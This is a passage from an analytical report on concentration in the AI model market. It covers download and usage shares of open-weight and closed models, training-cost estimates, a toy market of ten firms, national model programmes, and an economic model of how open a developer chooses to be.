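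Concentration then fell, most steeply in early 2024. The release of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, led thousands of individuals and online communities to adapt it to particular styles. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top twenty rose from about 20% to more than half. In 2025 the index started to rise again as DeepSeek and Qwen took a larger share of downloads. The fall and renewed rise both appeared when the revised version of the study repeated the analysis with a six-month limit on a model's age, and again with no limit.

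The fall is weaker evidence about language models than it seems, because Longpre and colleagues counted them together with image generators, speech models and embedding models. Among the most downloaded models, text generation accounted for only about a fifth of downloads in 2025. Some of the new diversity therefore came from new kinds of model, which did not widen the choice of chatbots. Lambert and Brand's narrower count of language models is a better guide to that choice.

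Longpre and colleagues also report that DeepSeek and Qwen had 14% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. This is best read as a minimum. The ranking behind it puts a repackager, lmstudio-community, first with 16.4%, so repackaged copies evidently do not count toward the original developers' shares.

### Hugging Face's figures for 2026

Hugging Face's summer 2026 report on open models, which covers the first seven months of the year, puts Qwen's downloads at 2,045 million, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. Google's models had about 418 million and Meta's 227 million, figures that Rai (2026) also reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. Qwen thus had 76% of the three companies' combined downloads. It also had 151,448 derivatives, compared with Google's 82,506, and people were adding 180 to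 210 a day.

Alibaba claimed higher figures for Qwen, with 3 billion downloads and over 300,000 derivatives. The download figure is cumulative and includes other platforms, such as Alibaba's own ModelScope, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). The derivative count may be higher because Alibaba used a looser definition. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, but over 200,000 when it included every model tagged "Qwen". Qwen leads by a wide margin on any of these figures.

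Hugging Face's spring report says that the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6% of all downloads. Longpre and colleagues report the same percentage for a much larger group, the 2,875 models that were among the weekly top 200 at some point in five years. Hugging Face probably took the number from them, in which case downloads are less concentrated than its sentence implies.

### What downloads and OpenRouter traffic miss

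Hugging Face logs a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files, and automated tests do this constantly. For example, vLLM, a widely used program for running models, fetches Meta's old OPT-125M model as part of its own testing. Such repeated requests can inflate download counts. Hugging Face counted 1.55 billion downloads of a single model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, in seven months of 2026. Longpre and colleagues, who removed same-day repeats, counted 2.2 billion over five years for all 851,000 models in their study. The site has grown a lot since, but repeated fetching probably explains much of the difference.

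Download counts understate the use of models in large deployments. A company can download a model once, copy it to thousands of processors and serve millions of customers, but Hugging Face logs only one download. Cloud services also keep their own copies. According to theCUBE Research, Qwen had about 55 times as many downloads as Moonshot, but that ratio does not capture use of hosted products built on Moonshot's models, such as Cursor's Composer 2.

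Both errors favour small models, where Qwen is strongest. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer had 32.9 million downloads, while everything released by OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Moonshot, Zhipu AI and MiniMax had 32.8 million combined. DeepSeek leads among very large models, with 60% of the downloads on Lambert and Brand's list of the ten most downloaded models above 250 billion parameters. Qwen has 3%. The effective number of families on that list is 2.4, so large models are also concentrated, but a regulator who prepared only for a flaw in Qwen would be unprepared for one in DeepSeek.

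Token counts avoid these problems but have others. The main public source is OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one API. In June 2025 DeepSeek's models handled up to 75.6% of the open-model tokens in its data, so the effective number was below 1.8. By January 2026 DeepSeek's share had fallen to 31.1%, and Xiaomi, which had released MiMo-V2-Flash only in December, had 27.2%. The effective number had risen to between 3.8 and 5.9. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero that August. Qwen did not lead in June 2025 or January 2026, although it dominated derivatives throughout.

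OpenRouter's customers are not typical. Longpre and colleagues considered using its data but decided against it, because its users and selection of models are limited and its traffic leans towards models that have no API elsewhere. Its data also excludes models that companies run on their own machines. Lambert and Brand received data on only the ten most used open models each month, so a developer like Alibaba, whose use is spread over many models, can have substantial traffic but barely appear. The swings between months may partly reflect one new release pushing others out of the top ten.

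### Counting closed models

Outsiders cannot count closed models the way they count open-weight ones. Developers do not publish how many tokens each model serves, and without the weights an assessor usually cannot trace derivatives to a base model. In practice, assessors count developers instead, usually weighting them by business spending or reported business use. Most of these estimates come from surveys.

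The National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* reports mid-2025 estimates from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Another venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), surveyed 100 chief information officers and put OpenAI at about 56% of large companies' spending on models. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports what those officers expected for 2026. The most recent figures, published in November 2026 in Rojas (2026), *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, cover only coding.

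| Estimate | Largest shares | Effective number of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, business use, mid-2025 (The National Law Review) | Anthropic 32%, OpenAI 25%, Google 20% | 4.1 to 4.9 |
| a16z, large companies' spending, forecast for 2026 (The Decoder) | OpenAI 53%, Anthropic 18%, Google 18% | 2.8 to 2.9 |
| Business spending on coding, 2026 (Rojas) | Two companies with 70%, one of them with a majority | At most 3.4 |

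Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic and a16z in OpenAI, and each firm's survey ranked the company it had invested in first. Anthropic later earned more than any competitor, in July 2026, despite charging more per token, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*, so a16z's respondents probably expected too much of OpenAI. The ranking matters less for the count than the sizes of the shares, and all three estimates imply about three to five effective developers, or fewer.

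Adoption rates cannot go into the index because they are not shares. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* reports that in April 2026, 34.4% of firms using Ramp, a company that processes business payments, paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI. Many may have paid both, and each firm counts equally regardless of how much it spends.

#### Putting open and closed together

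Menlo Ventures' mid-2025 estimates, in which closed models handled 87% of the work and open models 13%, also allow a rough count for the whole business market. The three largest developers contribute 0.205 to *H*. If open models are as concentrated as February's derivatives, they add 0.13² × 0.49, or 0.008, and the effective number for the market is 4.7. If they are as varied as the longer-run shares allow, they add 0.003 and it is 4.8. Both figures assume that the remaining closed-model work is split among many small developers. Nearly tripling the effective number of open families would therefore have barely changed the effective number for the market. Moving a larger share of work from closed models to open ones would have changed it much more.

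The open share may well be higher now. It also depends on whether models are weighted by usage or by revenue. Longpre and colleagues cite November 2025 work by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue in which closed models had 80% of usage but 95% of revenue, which is almost five times as much revenue per unit of use as open models. Weighting by revenue would therefore have cut the open share from 20% to 5%.

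Spending on applications is even harder to trace to the underlying models. *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (Menlo Ventures, 2026) estimates that businesses spent $177 billion on deploying AI this year, over four times as much as the year before. Menlo Ventures earlier estimated that more than half of such spending in 2025 went to applications, whose sellers need not disclose which model they use. For instance, money paid to Cursor for Composer 2 would look like spending on a separate American model unless the assessor knew that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5.

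A count for the whole market also does not measure how much each customer depends on any one supplier. In a16z's survey, 81% of companies used three or more model families. A company has alternatives if it can send the same task to any of the three, but if it uses one for coding, another for customer service and the third for search, a failure in any of them stops that work as if the company had no other supplier.

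## Estimating how open weights and closed APIs change the number of models

To tell how open weights or closed APIs changed the number of upstream models in use, an assessor has to estimate what the same companies would otherwise have done. Counting the models is not enough, because nobody can observe the same market under different rules. For example, if Harvey had been unable to download Kimi K3, it would probably have kept using closed models, and the number of upstream models would have been the same. But if Harvey would have pretrained a legal model from scratch, the release of Kimi K3 reduced the number by one. Which is more likely depends largely on the cost of pretraining.

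### What training costs

Developers seldom publish what they spend on training, so outsiders estimate it from the number of arithmetic operations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars as follows:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per processor-hour

They assume that training runs on Nvidia's H800 processor, which performs up to 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, that pretraining achieves roughly 15% to 35% of that speed, and that a processor rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Under these assumptions, Kimi K2.5's 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations would cost $7 million to $33 million.

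Adapting an existing model takes far less computation than training one from scratch. Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion tokens, and a version for Southeast Asia was trained on another 100 billion, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the original run took about 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations and the additional training took 1/360 of that.

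Pretraining a small model falls in between. AI Singapore, the national research programme, reports in *SEA-LION* that it pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model in 22 days on 256 of Nvidia's older A100 processors, or about 135,000 processor-hours. At the other extreme, the most expensive model in Epoch AI's data up to 2025 cost $388 million, according to Malik's *70 Years of AI*.

| Training | Estimated computing cost |
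|---|---|
| A LoRA adapter, ten hours on one processor | $15 to $30 |
| 100 billion further tokens for Qwen3-32B | $23,000 to $108,000 |
| Pretraining SEA-LION 7B | $200,000 to $410,000 |
| Pretraining Kimi K2.5 | $7 million to $33 million |
| Pretraining Qwen3-32B | $8 million to $39 million |
| The most expensive model up to 2025 (Malik) | $388 million |

All of these estimates except Malik's use the same range of rental prices, so they are better for comparing the rows than for setting a budget.

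They also leave out the work that comes before a successful run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that the final runs behind its released models took only 9.6% of it. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Final runs took 22.6% of the $141 million that the Chinese developer MiniMax spent over a year, and 12.3% of the $216 million that Zhipu AI spent. Salaries are an additional cost, and a 2024 Epoch AI study of frontier models put research staff at 29% to 49% of the cost of development. A new developer therefore needs several times the price of the final run, although MiniMax and Zhipu AI spent only about 3% and 4% of OpenAI's computing budget.

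### How many developers can pay

The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify models that pose systemic risks. A training run of that size costs $12 million to $56 million by Denain and Wu's formula. Epoch AI has identified 33 models at or above the threshold, the latest from mid-2025. They come from twelve developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Inflection, ByteDance, Zhipu AI, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33. Epoch AI thought another 22 models probably fell below the threshold but could not rule them out.

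Twelve is a low estimate of the number of developers that can now pretrain a competitive model. The list is more than a year old, and the threshold excludes some strong models, such as Kimi K2.5, which falls short of it by over 40%.

The number of models above a fixed threshold will also rise regardless of openness, because developers spend more each year and processors improve. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 (10 and 80 in its alternative scenarios) and over 200 by 2030. Epoch AI counted only new training runs, so it treated DeepSeek V3 and its derivative R1 as one model. A regulator who wants to know whether the frontier is opening up should use a threshold set relative to the largest training run. In a typical year since 2010, about three notable models used more than a tenth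 as much computing power as the largest run, and that number has grown by only about 11% a year.

### How open weights change the count

When a developer publishes strong weights, more companies can offer a model under their own name. This entry effect is the least disputed of the three effects of open weights. *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, expected it mainly among companies that sell applications. These companies avoid the cost of pretraining, and no closed developer can shut them out by cutting off their API access. Their products increase the number of branded models but not the number of upstream models.

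Entrants may also find it easier to stay with the model family they started from. According to *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a company that runs a fine-tuned model learns from its users how to test and adapt that family, which makes the family's next release more attractive. The paper also notes that publicly available tools and models counteract this by making it cheaper to switch.

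Open weights also give companies less reason to pretrain. This substitution effect could be large, given the figures in the cost table. A company that wants a model with 32 billion parameters can spend $8 million or more on computing to pretrain one, or adapt Qwen3-32B for around $100,000 or less. Each company that adapts a model when it would otherwise have pretrained one reduces the number of upstream models by one. Substitution can also occur when closed developers lose revenue. NTIA cites a concern that customers will use free models instead of paying these developers, who will then invest less in expensive research.

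Knowledge spillovers increase the number of upstream models. Google published the architecture of BERT, so anyone with enough computing power could pretrain a model of the same design. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, report that BERT's performance led to a proliferation of foundation models, many of them open. More recently, Moonshot trained new weights for Kimi K2 using an architecture very close to DeepSeek V3's. Spillovers depend more on published methods, code and data than on weights, because a company that downloads only the weights can adapt the model but learns little about how to train another.

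### How closed APIs change the count

Closed developers usually keep both their methods and their weights secret, so a rival that wants a comparable model has to repeat much of the work. If it succeeds, there is one more upstream model. Repeating the work is expensive. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion, or nine tenths of its computing budget for research, on something other than final training runs. A rival that already knew what worked could in principle have saved up to that amount.

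Rivals learn a good deal despite the secrecy. Denain and Wu mention publications, rumours, distillation and the knowledge that something is possible. They reasoned that companies behind the frontier should therefore need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits that prediction, but Zhipu AI's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% without its video models, although that is a lower bound because the researchers could not subtract the experiments for those models. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive, and three companies are too few to estimate how much a follower saves.

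Secrecy also protects revenue, which pays for more training. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. That spending covers more than training, but growth on this scale makes it hard to argue that free models have left the leading closed developers short of money. But the training this money funds mostly produces successors to the same companies' existing models. OpenAI alone made eight of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, and a flaw in its policies or methods could affect all eight.

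High fixed costs limit how many closed developers can survive. If customers spend *R* a year and each developer has to spend at least *F* a year to keep up, the market can support at most *R*/*F* developers. If *R* is $100 billion and *F* is $20 billion, the limit is five. The limit falls when the cost of keeping up grows faster than customer spending. Poleg shows in *The price of the frontier* that the cost of the most expensive training run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, so customer spending has to grow very fast to keep the limit from falling. Free open models lower the limit further if they reduce what customers will pay.

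### A toy market of ten firms

A small invented example shows how entry, substitution and spillovers combine. Ten firms, A to J, can each buy from a closed API or pretrain a model for their own business. Pretraining costs each firm $30 million. Before that cost, firm A would gain $100 million from pretraining instead of buying, and firms B to J would gain $80, $60, $40, $20, $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2 million, respectively. Without open weights, A, B, C and D pretrain and the other six buy, so the ten firms have four branded models and four upstream models.

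Now A publishes its weights. Fine-tuning them costs $3 million and brings a firm 60% of what a model pretrained for its business would. A firm that could gain *v* therefore earns *v* − 30 by pretraining and 0.6*v* − 3 by fine-tuning. It pretrains only if

0.4*v* > 27,

which means that *v* must exceed $67.5 million. B still pretrains. C would earn $30 million by pretraining but $33 million by fine-tuning, so it switches, and so does D. E, F, G and H can now afford a model of their own, while I and J still cannot. The number of branded models doubles to eight and the number of upstream models halves to two.

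Suppose instead that A publishes its methods along with the weights, and that the methods cut the other firms' pretraining cost from $30 million to $10 million, with nothing else changed. The condition becomes 0.4*v* > 7, so any firm that could gain more than $17.5 million pretrains. That includes C and D, as before, and also E, which had no model at the start. F, G and H fine-tune A's model. The firms now have eight branded models and five upstream models, more of each than before the release.

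| | No open weights | A publishes weights | A publishes weights and methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branded models | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Upstream models | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Effective number of upstream models | 3.6 | 1.6 | 3.8 |

The last row assumes that each firm uses its model in proportion to its potential gain, and leaves out the firms that buy from an API. The effective number rises less than the plain count because three of the entrants depend on A.

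In this example, the methods have to cut the cost of pretraining by more than 37% to bring the number of upstream models back to four, and by more than 63% to raise it to five. Denain and Wu found that final runs took less than a quarter of the computing budget at all three companies, so savings that large may be possible, but their figures do not show that followers achieve them.

The quality of the open model matters as much as the cost, because a better model can displace more pretraining. If fine-tuning A's weights delivered 90% of the gain, B would switch too, leaving only one upstream model, unless pretraining became cheaper. The example leaves out competition between the ten firms. Eight branded models would probably drive prices down, making pretraining less worthwhile than calculated.

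### National models in Singapore and Japan

SEA-LION, a national model for Southeast Asian languages, looks like a clear case of substitution. AI Singapore pretrained the first version from scratch, in sizes of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, then began adapting other developers' models. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presented versions built on Llama and Gemma, and AI Singapore later added Qwen. The team did no pretraining for the latest Qwen version, from May 2026. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* describes a model made entirely by distillation and merging, with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model as the base and a much larger Qwen model as the teacher.

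The loss was small, though. On MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, the original SEA-LION 7B scored 26.9%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. AI Singapore also probably could not have pretrained a strong successor. Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, put the budget of Singapore's national model programme at S$70 million (a little over US$50 million), which also covers a second model, MERaLiON. That might have paid for one final training run on the scale of Qwen3-32B, but hardly for the experiments and staff needed to prepare for it.

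SEA-LION is built on several upstream models, so Singapore is less dependent on Alibaba than it appears in Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, which describes SEA-LION only as built on Qwen. Montalan (2026), a member of the SEA-LION team, announced that AI Singapore was releasing version 4.5 in two forms, one based on Qwen and the other on Google's Gemma 4. Thian's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* lists Llama and the Swiss public model Apertus as further bases, and AI Singapore plans to add others. A buyer could therefore choose two SEA-LION models with separately pretrained weights. SEA-LION does not increase the number of upstream models in the world, but it brings four existing ones to customers in the region under a single brand.

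Abeja, a Japanese company with state support, is more likely a case of pure entry. NEDO, the Japanese agency that funds industrial research, lists three models from its project, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-7B. The project aimed to make capable models smaller and cheaper to run. *List of developers selected for the computational resource support program*, from Japan's industry ministry, METI, gives its title as "Model Compression for Specialized Model Development". Compression has to start from an existing model, either the company's own or someone else's. Without Qwen, Abeja would probably have used another open model. Rakuten's much larger model, which has DeepSeek V3's architecture, is harder to judge, since nobody outside the company knows what it would otherwise have done with its grant.

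Other Japanese developers still pretrain. The National Institute of Informatics (NII) released two models in April 2026 that it had trained from scratch, according to JST's *NII develops new domestic LL trained on a high-quality corpus* (2026). NII found that both performed about as well in Japanese as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and it plans a model with 332 billion parameters. Preferred Networks also describes its PLaMo models as developed fully from scratch. Developers evidently still have reasons to pretrain despite free access to Qwen, especially when they value control over the training data or public money covers the cost.

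Japan has a likely case of spillover too. SB Intuitions, a subsidiary of the telecoms company SoftBank, developed its own Sarashina models with datasets and training software that Nvidia had published, according to GamesBeat's *Japanese companies embrace Nvidia Nemotron open models*. Stockmark built its document-reading model directly on one of Nvidia's models. SoftBank is rich enough that SB Intuitions might have trained its models anyway, so Nvidia's releases may have made those models cheaper or better without increasing their number.

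### American models on Chinese bases

Entry explains Composer 2 and Tenet, two large American models with Chinese bases, better than substitution does, because neither Cursor nor Harvey is known to have abandoned a pretraining project to use Moonshot's weights. Cursor's later decision to train a model from scratch suggests that the effect of open weights can change over time. A company that adapts an open model gains customers, revenue and engineers experienced in large training runs, all of which make pretraining more feasible. In the toy market, this would correspond to firm F growing until it could afford to do what E did.

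Only a minority of American businesses pay for platforms that host open models, including Chinese ones. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports Ramp data showing that 6.1% of businesses that spend money on AI paid for such a platform in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January. The figure leaves out companies that run open models on their own machines and most customers of Cursor and Harvey, so the share of businesses that depend on a Chinese base model is probably higher.

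### Chinese developers that pretrain and publish

China is the most important test of the substitution effect, because companies there can download each other's best models. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports that Stanford researchers found more than a dozen Chinese organizations openly publishing strong models. If free weights usually displaced pretraining, most Chinese developers would by now be adapting Qwen or DeepSeek instead. The researchers named DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, Moonshot, MiniMax, Baichuan, StepFun, 01.AI, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and ByteDance. Epoch AI's list for the whole world has the same number of developers, and only three appear on both lists.

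Some of them may not be separate upstream developers. The dispute over Huawei's Pangu shows that claims of training from scratch can be uncertain. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* also found that use is far more concentrated than supply. But weight tests found no significant relation between DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, so at least some of these companies have continued to pretrain even though they could have used a rival's weights for free.

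It is harder to show that openness caused Chinese laboratories to pretrain their own models. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, argues that open collaboration speeds up these laboratories' work. That is plausible, and Moonshot's use of a design like DeepSeek's is consistent with it. But China also has a large home market and several technology companies with money to invest, which would have supported multiple developers even if every model had been closed. Baidu, for example, had long trained its own Ernie models when it published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025, so the release added a model to download without adding an upstream model.

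On this evidence, open release has probably reduced the number of small regional upstream models and increased the number of capable ones, mainly because Chinese developers learned from one another. The increase is less certain than the reduction. An assessor could test it by asking developers which published methods they used and whether they would have gone ahead without them. For publicly funded models, grant applications would be better evidence than answers given years later, because they show whether, before a suitable open model appeared, the developer planned to pretrain its own.

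### The dispute over competition

NTIA warned in 2024 that open weights could create a "perception of more competition" than there is. Many companies might appear to be supplying AI while a few still controlled most of the computing power and skilled staff. The agency contrasted Meta, which expected to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors by the end of that year, with leading universities, which had hundreds. It thought open weights were unlikely to affect the developers of advanced models much but could make the market for applications more competitive. It also hoped open weights would disrupt monoculture by giving companies alternatives to the leading closed models, but noted that a popular open model could create its own monoculture. Qwen's large share of new derivatives suggests this worry was reasonable.

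David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made a broader argument the same year in their *Nature* paper, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They argued that openness alone leaves the power of the largest technology companies intact, because those companies control the resources needed to build and run AI at scale. NTIA quoted an earlier version of the argument, which noted that even the most open system is expensive to train and to run for many users. They added that some companies had embraced open source to set technical standards and benefit from other people's unpaid work. According to another analysis that NTIA cites, Google and Facebook had done something similar with TensorFlow and PyTorch, the free software in which most researchers write their models.

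The replies to NTIA mostly concerned competition between applications. The investment firm a16z argued that open models prevent a few gatekeepers from controlling who can use AI. Mozilla thought open models would make it cheaper to switch suppliers, but agreed that openness alone was not enough. Hugging Face pointed out that developers had adapted open models to run on ordinary processors, which reduces dependence on cloud companies. A group led by Rishi Bommasani accepted part of the critics' case, since it expected more competition in applications but not in computing or specialized hardware. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* reports that in July 2026 a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source organizations published a letter repeating the argument that open weights strengthen competition and help customers avoid dependence on one supplier.

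*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) goes further and calls foundation models a commodity. It argues that each additional dollar of pretraining buys less of an advantage over open models, and that closed developers have no real lead in training data because most of it comes from the public internet. If that were right, closed developers would have to compete on something other than their models. But closed models still lead general benchmarks, and Anthropic is increasing its computing spending about fourfold a year, which it would have little reason to do if models were already interchangeable.

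Much of the disagreement disappears when competition between applications is distinguished from the number of upstream models. More legal assistants and coding tools can reach the market without any company pretraining a new model. Supporters of open weights can therefore be right about applications while NTIA is also right that the variety is partly an illusion.

NTIA was too pessimistic about the number of upstream models. It did not foresee that several developers with a small fraction of the leaders' computing budgets would publish models close to the frontier within two years. Widder, Whittaker and West's point about computing power has held up better. According to Denain and Wu, MiniMax rents all the computing power for its research from cloud companies and Zhipu AI rents most of what it uses, so even developers that pretrain their own models depend on other companies for computing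 power.

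## Judging whether developers will keep releasing weights

The supply of open upstream models depends on companies that pay to train models and then give them away. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, has said, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), from the software analyst firm RedMonk, quotes him and argues that open release makes sense mainly as support for some other business. A developer is therefore likely to keep releasing weights for as long as doing so helps the business that brings in its revenue.

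### Why companies give models away

Nvidia sells the processors that models run on, and its free Nemotron models help it sell more of them. It would have less reason to keep releasing weights if its profit margins on chips shrank. IBM sells consulting and software, and a client that builds on IBM's Granite models has closer ties to IBM than one that uses another company's models. IBM might stop releasing weights if its clients were just as willing to buy its services around another company's free model.

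Alibaba publishes Qwen models partly to bring customers to its cloud, where it charges for running them. But other cloud companies can run the same weights without paying to train them. If they took most of the business, Alibaba would lose this reason to publish. It has already put the largest version of Qwen 3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, under a licence that restricts commercial use.

Meta earns its money from advertising. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, argued in 2024 that releasing the Llama models didn't undercut Meta's revenue the way it would for a company that sells access to models, according to Fortune (2025). That argument would be weaker if Meta sold access too, and in April 2026 it moved toward doing so by offering selected partners its Muse Spark model through an API.

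Moonshot released weights to gain recognition. Graham and Xu recount in *Kimi's Tightrope* that its first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to make later ones open-weight. This brought in users, who sent feedback, and helped attract investors. Moonshot has less to gain from recognition now that it is well known, and it needs revenue as it moves towards a stock market listing. Herald Business' *Kimi K3 is open-source, but most users will still pay* describes Chinese developers charging so little that their losses grow with the number of users.

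Outsiders sometimes suspect that a developer releases weights to weaken its rivals. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, David Nicholson of the research firm Futurum suggested in TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model* that it might be trying to undermine the American market with cheap models. RedMonk thinks releasing open weights is no more a form of dumping than releasing open-source software is. Whatever the intention, a free model limits what closed developers can charge, because their customers could switch, as Alderson argues in *Open weights are quietly closing up*. A company loses the motive to weaken rivals this way once it wants to sell its own models at a profit. DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026, which Mozilla describes as the first rise in an open model's list price.

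Governments pay some of the cost. China has an $8 billion AI investment fund, and RedMonk lists Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu AI among the companies that such funds help subsidize. This support would do less for openness if the Chinese government began to put profits first. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) describes Chinese policy as already shifting towards monetization, although Xi Jinping has restated the country's commitment to open source. The American government's AI Action Plan also treats open-weight models as strategic, according to State of AI's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics*.

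Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used data from Hugging Face and model documentation to estimate how much openness is worth to developers. In their preliminary estimates, the immediate benefits cover less than half of the immediate cost. They argue that later gains make up the difference, as other developers adapt the model, its owner learns from their work, and the owner's next model is better and attracts more users. They inferred the size of these gains by assuming that each owner had chosen the level of openness that was best for it in the long run, so they cannot distinguish an owner that overestimated the gains from one that judged them correctly. If they are right, many releases depend on the expectation of later gains, and a developer could quickly stop releasing weights once its investors lost patience.

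### A two-period model of openness

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, revised in November 2026, formally models how open a developer should be if its customer may later switch to a rival. It defines openness as all the information, tools and rights that make a foundation model easier to adapt, from documentation for a closed API to downloadable weights.

The model has three companies and two periods. In period 1, an incumbent developer is the only supplier. It chooses a high or low fee, *w*₁, and a level of openness, η₁. A deployer, such as the maker of a coding assistant, then decides how much effort, *Q*₁, to put into adapting the incumbent's model. Users respond to quality, so *Q*₁ also measures how much they use the product. The deployer earns θ per unit of use, pays the fee, and spends *cQ*₁²/(1 + η₁) on adaptation. Its most profitable effort is

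*Q*₁ = (1 + η₁)(θ − *w*₁) ÷ 2*c*,

so a lower fee or greater openness leads to more use.

In period 2, an entrant offers a competing model at the low fee. The deployer's experience with the incumbent's models divides its cost of staying by 1 + *kQ*₁, where *k* is the strength of learning. The incumbent's openness divides the deployer's cost of switching by 1 + η₁. Both developers are now as open as possible, since no further rival is coming, and the incumbent has to match the low fee. The deployer therefore stays only if

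*kQ*₁ ≥ η₁.

At a given fee, the incumbent always earns more by being more open, as long as this doesn't change whether the deployer stays. That leaves three strategies. With Harvest, the incumbent is fully open, charges the high fee and lets the deployer leave. With Defend, it charges the high fee but is only as open as it can be without losing the deployer. With Dominate, it charges the low fee, which increases use and learning and lets it be more open without losing the deployer.

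The paper illustrates the model with θ = 5, *c* = 1, fees of 2.5 and 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5. Its formulas then give these results:

| Strength of learning, *k* | Best strategy | Fee in period 1 | Openness in period 1 | Effect of a duty of full openness on welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | None |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 2.7 times as high |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | 6% higher |
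| 0.265 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.48 | 7% lower |

When learning is weak, keeping the deployer costs the incumbent too much revenue. At *k* = 0.10, it would have to reduce its openness to 0.14, and it would lose more in period 1 than it gained in period 2. Once *k* passes about 0.19, the gain exceeds the loss, so the incumbent keeps the deployer and openness drops sharply. Openness then rises a little as stronger learning makes the deployer more reluctant to leave. Above about 0.24, the incumbent earns more by cutting its fee to build up experience with its models, and openness jumps.

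### When a duty of full openness lowers welfare

If the law requires full openness, the deployer will leave in period 2 whatever the incumbent does. The incumbent then has no reason to charge a low fee to keep the deployer, so it chooses Harvest. This changes nothing for an incumbent that would have chosen Harvest anyway. If it would have chosen Defend, the requirement raises welfare, because the fee stays the same and adaptation gets cheaper in both periods.

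An incumbent that would have chosen Dominate raises its fee. At *k* = 0.265, use in period 1 falls from 5.6 to 3.1, although the deployer can adapt the entrant's model slightly more cheaply in period 2. The paper calls this an openness trap when the loss in period 1 exceeds the gain in period 2. Welfare here means the three companies' profits plus the benefit to users. It excludes safety and the cost of compliance.

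In the paper's illustration, the trap exists only when *k* is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top of the range considered, and welfare falls by at most 9%. The gains under Defend are much larger. A regulator who thought every value of *k* in the range equally likely would therefore expect the duty to help. The trap is a special case even in this example, though the numbers are not estimates of a real market.

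Subsidies can also make a developer less open. If a government pays part of the deployer's fee, an incumbent near the boundary between Defend and Dominate may switch to Defend, raising its fee by more than the subsidy and reducing its openness. The same subsidy can make an incumbent near the boundary between Harvest and Defend fully open.

### The assumptions behind the result

The trap occurs only if full openness always drives the deployer away, and the paper limits *k* to values for which it does. The trap also requires that experience with one model be useless for another. If some experience carries over, as it probably does for a company that routes work to several models, the trap can disappear. It can also disappear if the incumbent's disclosures help the deployer adapt the incumbent's own model more than a rival's.

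The paper also assumes that the two developers' models are equally capable and leaves out the cost of training the next model. It therefore omits the benefit that Jamison and Yu consider most important, which is that the owner of an open model learns how to improve its successor. The deployer considers only the current period when choosing its effort, so it ignores the value of its own learning.

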